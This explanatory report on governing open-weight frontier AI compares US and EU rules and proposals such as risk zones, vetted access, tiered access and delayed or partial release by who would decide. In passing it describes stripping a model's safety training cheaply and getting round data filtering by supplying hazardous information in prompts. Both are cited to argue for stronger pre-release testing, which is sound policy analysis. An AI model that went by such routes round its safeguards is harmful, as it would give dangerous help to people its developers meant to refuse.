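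President Biden's 2023 order on AI set reporting requirements for the largest training runs, but President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. Trump's order of 2 June 2026 includes a system for agencies to share information about software flaws. Anthropic's commitments on early testing are voluntary. By November, as the dispute over Chinese models continued, officials were considering only whether to require disclosure when those models are used.

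One American rule does affect open weights, though indirectly. According to Alexander, chip rules that the Trump administration introduced in January 2026 require chipmakers to certify, among other things, that their customers promise not to disclose the weights of any model trained on the chips without informing the US government. He says the rules were part of a plan to sell certain chips to China. Customers would not need the government's permission, but informing it could give officials time to object.

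The European Union's AI Act goes further. It exempts open models from some paperwork unless they pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes when a developer uses more than 10²⁵ calculations in training. A common rule of thumb estimates the calculations like this:

training calculations ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens of training text

For Kimi K3, with 104 billion active parameters, the limit would be about 16 trillion tokens. Several developers have reported using more than that for large models, so a model like K3 could easily qualify.

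Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, test them against deliberate attacks, report serious incidents and protect them from intruders, whether or not they publish the weights. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) explains that a company that modifies someone else's model takes on the developer's duties if it significantly changes the model's abilities or risks. Regulators can enforce this rule against a known European business, but not against an anonymous person who removes the safeguards and uploads the result. The European Commission can also order a developer to withdraw a model from the market, but it cannot recall copies people have already downloaded.

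### Who would decide under other designs

Several proposals are meant to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading without leaving one company or ministry in charge. They differ most in who would make the decisions.

In his post for Anthropic, Dario Amodei proposed compulsory tests that would exempt weaker models, such as those from universities and startups. He says testing would have to be global to work, so China would have to join. Tse and colleagues propose a system of risk zones. They work for Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, which develops the open-weight GLM models and so has an interest in keeping open release possible.

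*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes letting qualified researchers apply for access to models that are too dangerous to publish. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes sorting models into three levels of access. Mark Zuckerberg's plan for Meta leaves safety decisions to the company's independent directors.

| Proposal | Who decides | What checks them |
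|---|---|---|
| Compulsory tests (Amodei) | Whoever sets the pass mark, presumably governments | The same tests for open and closed models |
| Risk zones (Tse and colleagues) | The developer | Outside auditors, and researchers who study the released weights |
| Verified access (Özcan and colleagues) | The developer, guided by public safety institutes | Common standards, if the institutes agree on them |
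| Access levels (Toh and Jain) | An independent evaluation body | Published criteria and evidence |
| Board review (Meta) | Independent directors | Shareholders, among whom Zuckerberg has a majority of the votes |

#### What a test can prove

Amodei's proposal depends on what happens when test results are unclear. Zhang quotes the computer scientist David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. If testers try 300 times to get dangerous help from a model and fail every time, they can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than one attempt in a hundred would succeed, but there could still be thousands of successes in a million attempts.

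Who bears the burden of proof therefore matters more than the test itself. If developers must prove that a model is safe, regulators could refuse almost any strong model, and only companies able to satisfy them would have strong models. If regulators must prove that a model is dangerous, some dangerous models will get through. In February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately funded state programme develop weapons of mass destruction, but it released the model as a closed service that it could monitor.

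Holding open and closed models to the same standard also takes more than identical tests. Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed the safety training from a version of Llama 2 for less than $200. Testing whether an open-weight model refuses dangerous requests therefore reveals little about how its users' modified versions will behave a week later. Tse and colleagues want developers to attack and retrain their own models before release, and to judge them by the worst result. Open models would then fail more often than closed ones with the same abilities, but for a reason that developers could examine and dispute.

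#### Release by level of risk

Tse and colleagues sort models into green, yellow and red zones. Developers may publish the weights of green models. They release yellow models first to vetted researchers or through a monitored service, and suspend the release of red models. Tse and colleagues weigh what a model can do, who might misuse it and where people would run it against how well society could cope. They say models well behind the best closed models need only light checks.

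Z.AI followed a similar procedure with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then customers could use it as a service, and Z.AI published the weights after completing its safety evaluations. This shows that a Chinese company releasing an open model can accept delays, not only American companies with closed ones. But Z.AI judged its own model, and no outsider had the power to stop the release.

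The zones also depend on how well each country can defend itself. A model might be safe to release where hospitals update their software every week and dangerous where they never do. Since people everywhere can download the weights, a developer has to consider the least prepared countries, or leave them to bear a risk they did not choose.

Once a model is public, Tse and colleagues rely partly on the websites that host models to check users and monitor what people publish. That would move power from developers to Hugging Face, which Nvidia has agreed to buy. Publishing the weights doesn't get rid of gatekeepers if most people find and download models through one company.

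#### Access with a right of appeal

Özcan and colleagues point to medical research, where projects such as UK Biobank give sensitive data only to scientists whose identity and security they have checked. Researchers could also work with a model on a protected system without receiving the weights. A virus laboratory would get far more help from this arrangement than from a filtered chatbot. Özcan and colleagues accept that some models might become too dangerous for any open release, which would leave most of the world without them.

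Toh and Jain would give the decision about access to a body independent of both developers and ministers. It would rate a model on its abilities, how independently it can act, the field it will be used in, and its purpose and safety record. The strictest rating would set the model's level, so a school tutor that could work unsupervised for days might end up in the top level. Toh and Jain compare this body to the IETF, which publishes technical standards for the internet. The comparison understates the body's power, because internet standards are voluntary and this body would decide who could use a product.

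Howard's warning about licensing boards applies here too, and the best safeguard would be a fair procedure. For example, a freelance researcher who looks for flaws in water companies' software could only hope that Anthropic picked her for Project Glasswing. If access depended on published criteria, she might have to prove her identity, secure her computers and show that she had reported earlier flaws responsibly. If she were refused, she would have to be told which condition she had failed, and a panel appointed by neither the developer nor the ministry could overturn the decision.

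Appeals would cost money and slow down urgent work, and a patient spy might meet every condition. Even so, appeals would make it much harder for a provider to refuse people because they work for a rival or criticise the government. Outside auditors could also check these decisions in bulk, for example by asking why a provider accepted large customers and rejected small ones. If the provider chose and paid the auditors, they would have a reason to be lenient, so someone else should appoint them.

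#### Delay and partial release

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued in 2025 for using the time before a dangerous capability spreads to build defences, rather than trying to prevent its spread permanently. This approach suits software better than biology, where defences take years to build. It also limits the power of whoever controls access, as long as the delay ends. A law could make each restriction expire after six months unless officials published new evidence for renewing it. Without an expiry date, a developer profiting from an exclusive product could keep finding reasons to extend the delay.

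Developers may also be able to release most of a model without the dangerous part. They can remove hazardous material from the training text, and Tse and colleagues report that models trained this way resist misuse much better than models made safe after training. The method has limits, because a user can supply the missing information in a prompt. Anthropic and the research company AE Studio have studied training a model in separate modules, so that the developer could publish the weights without the module for, say, designing viruses.

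Someone would still have to choose what to hold back, and outsiders would need to check that developers did not also withhold abilities that were profitable but not dangerous. But everyone else could keep the rest of the model permanently, without asking for access. So far, researchers have shown this approach to work only in small models.
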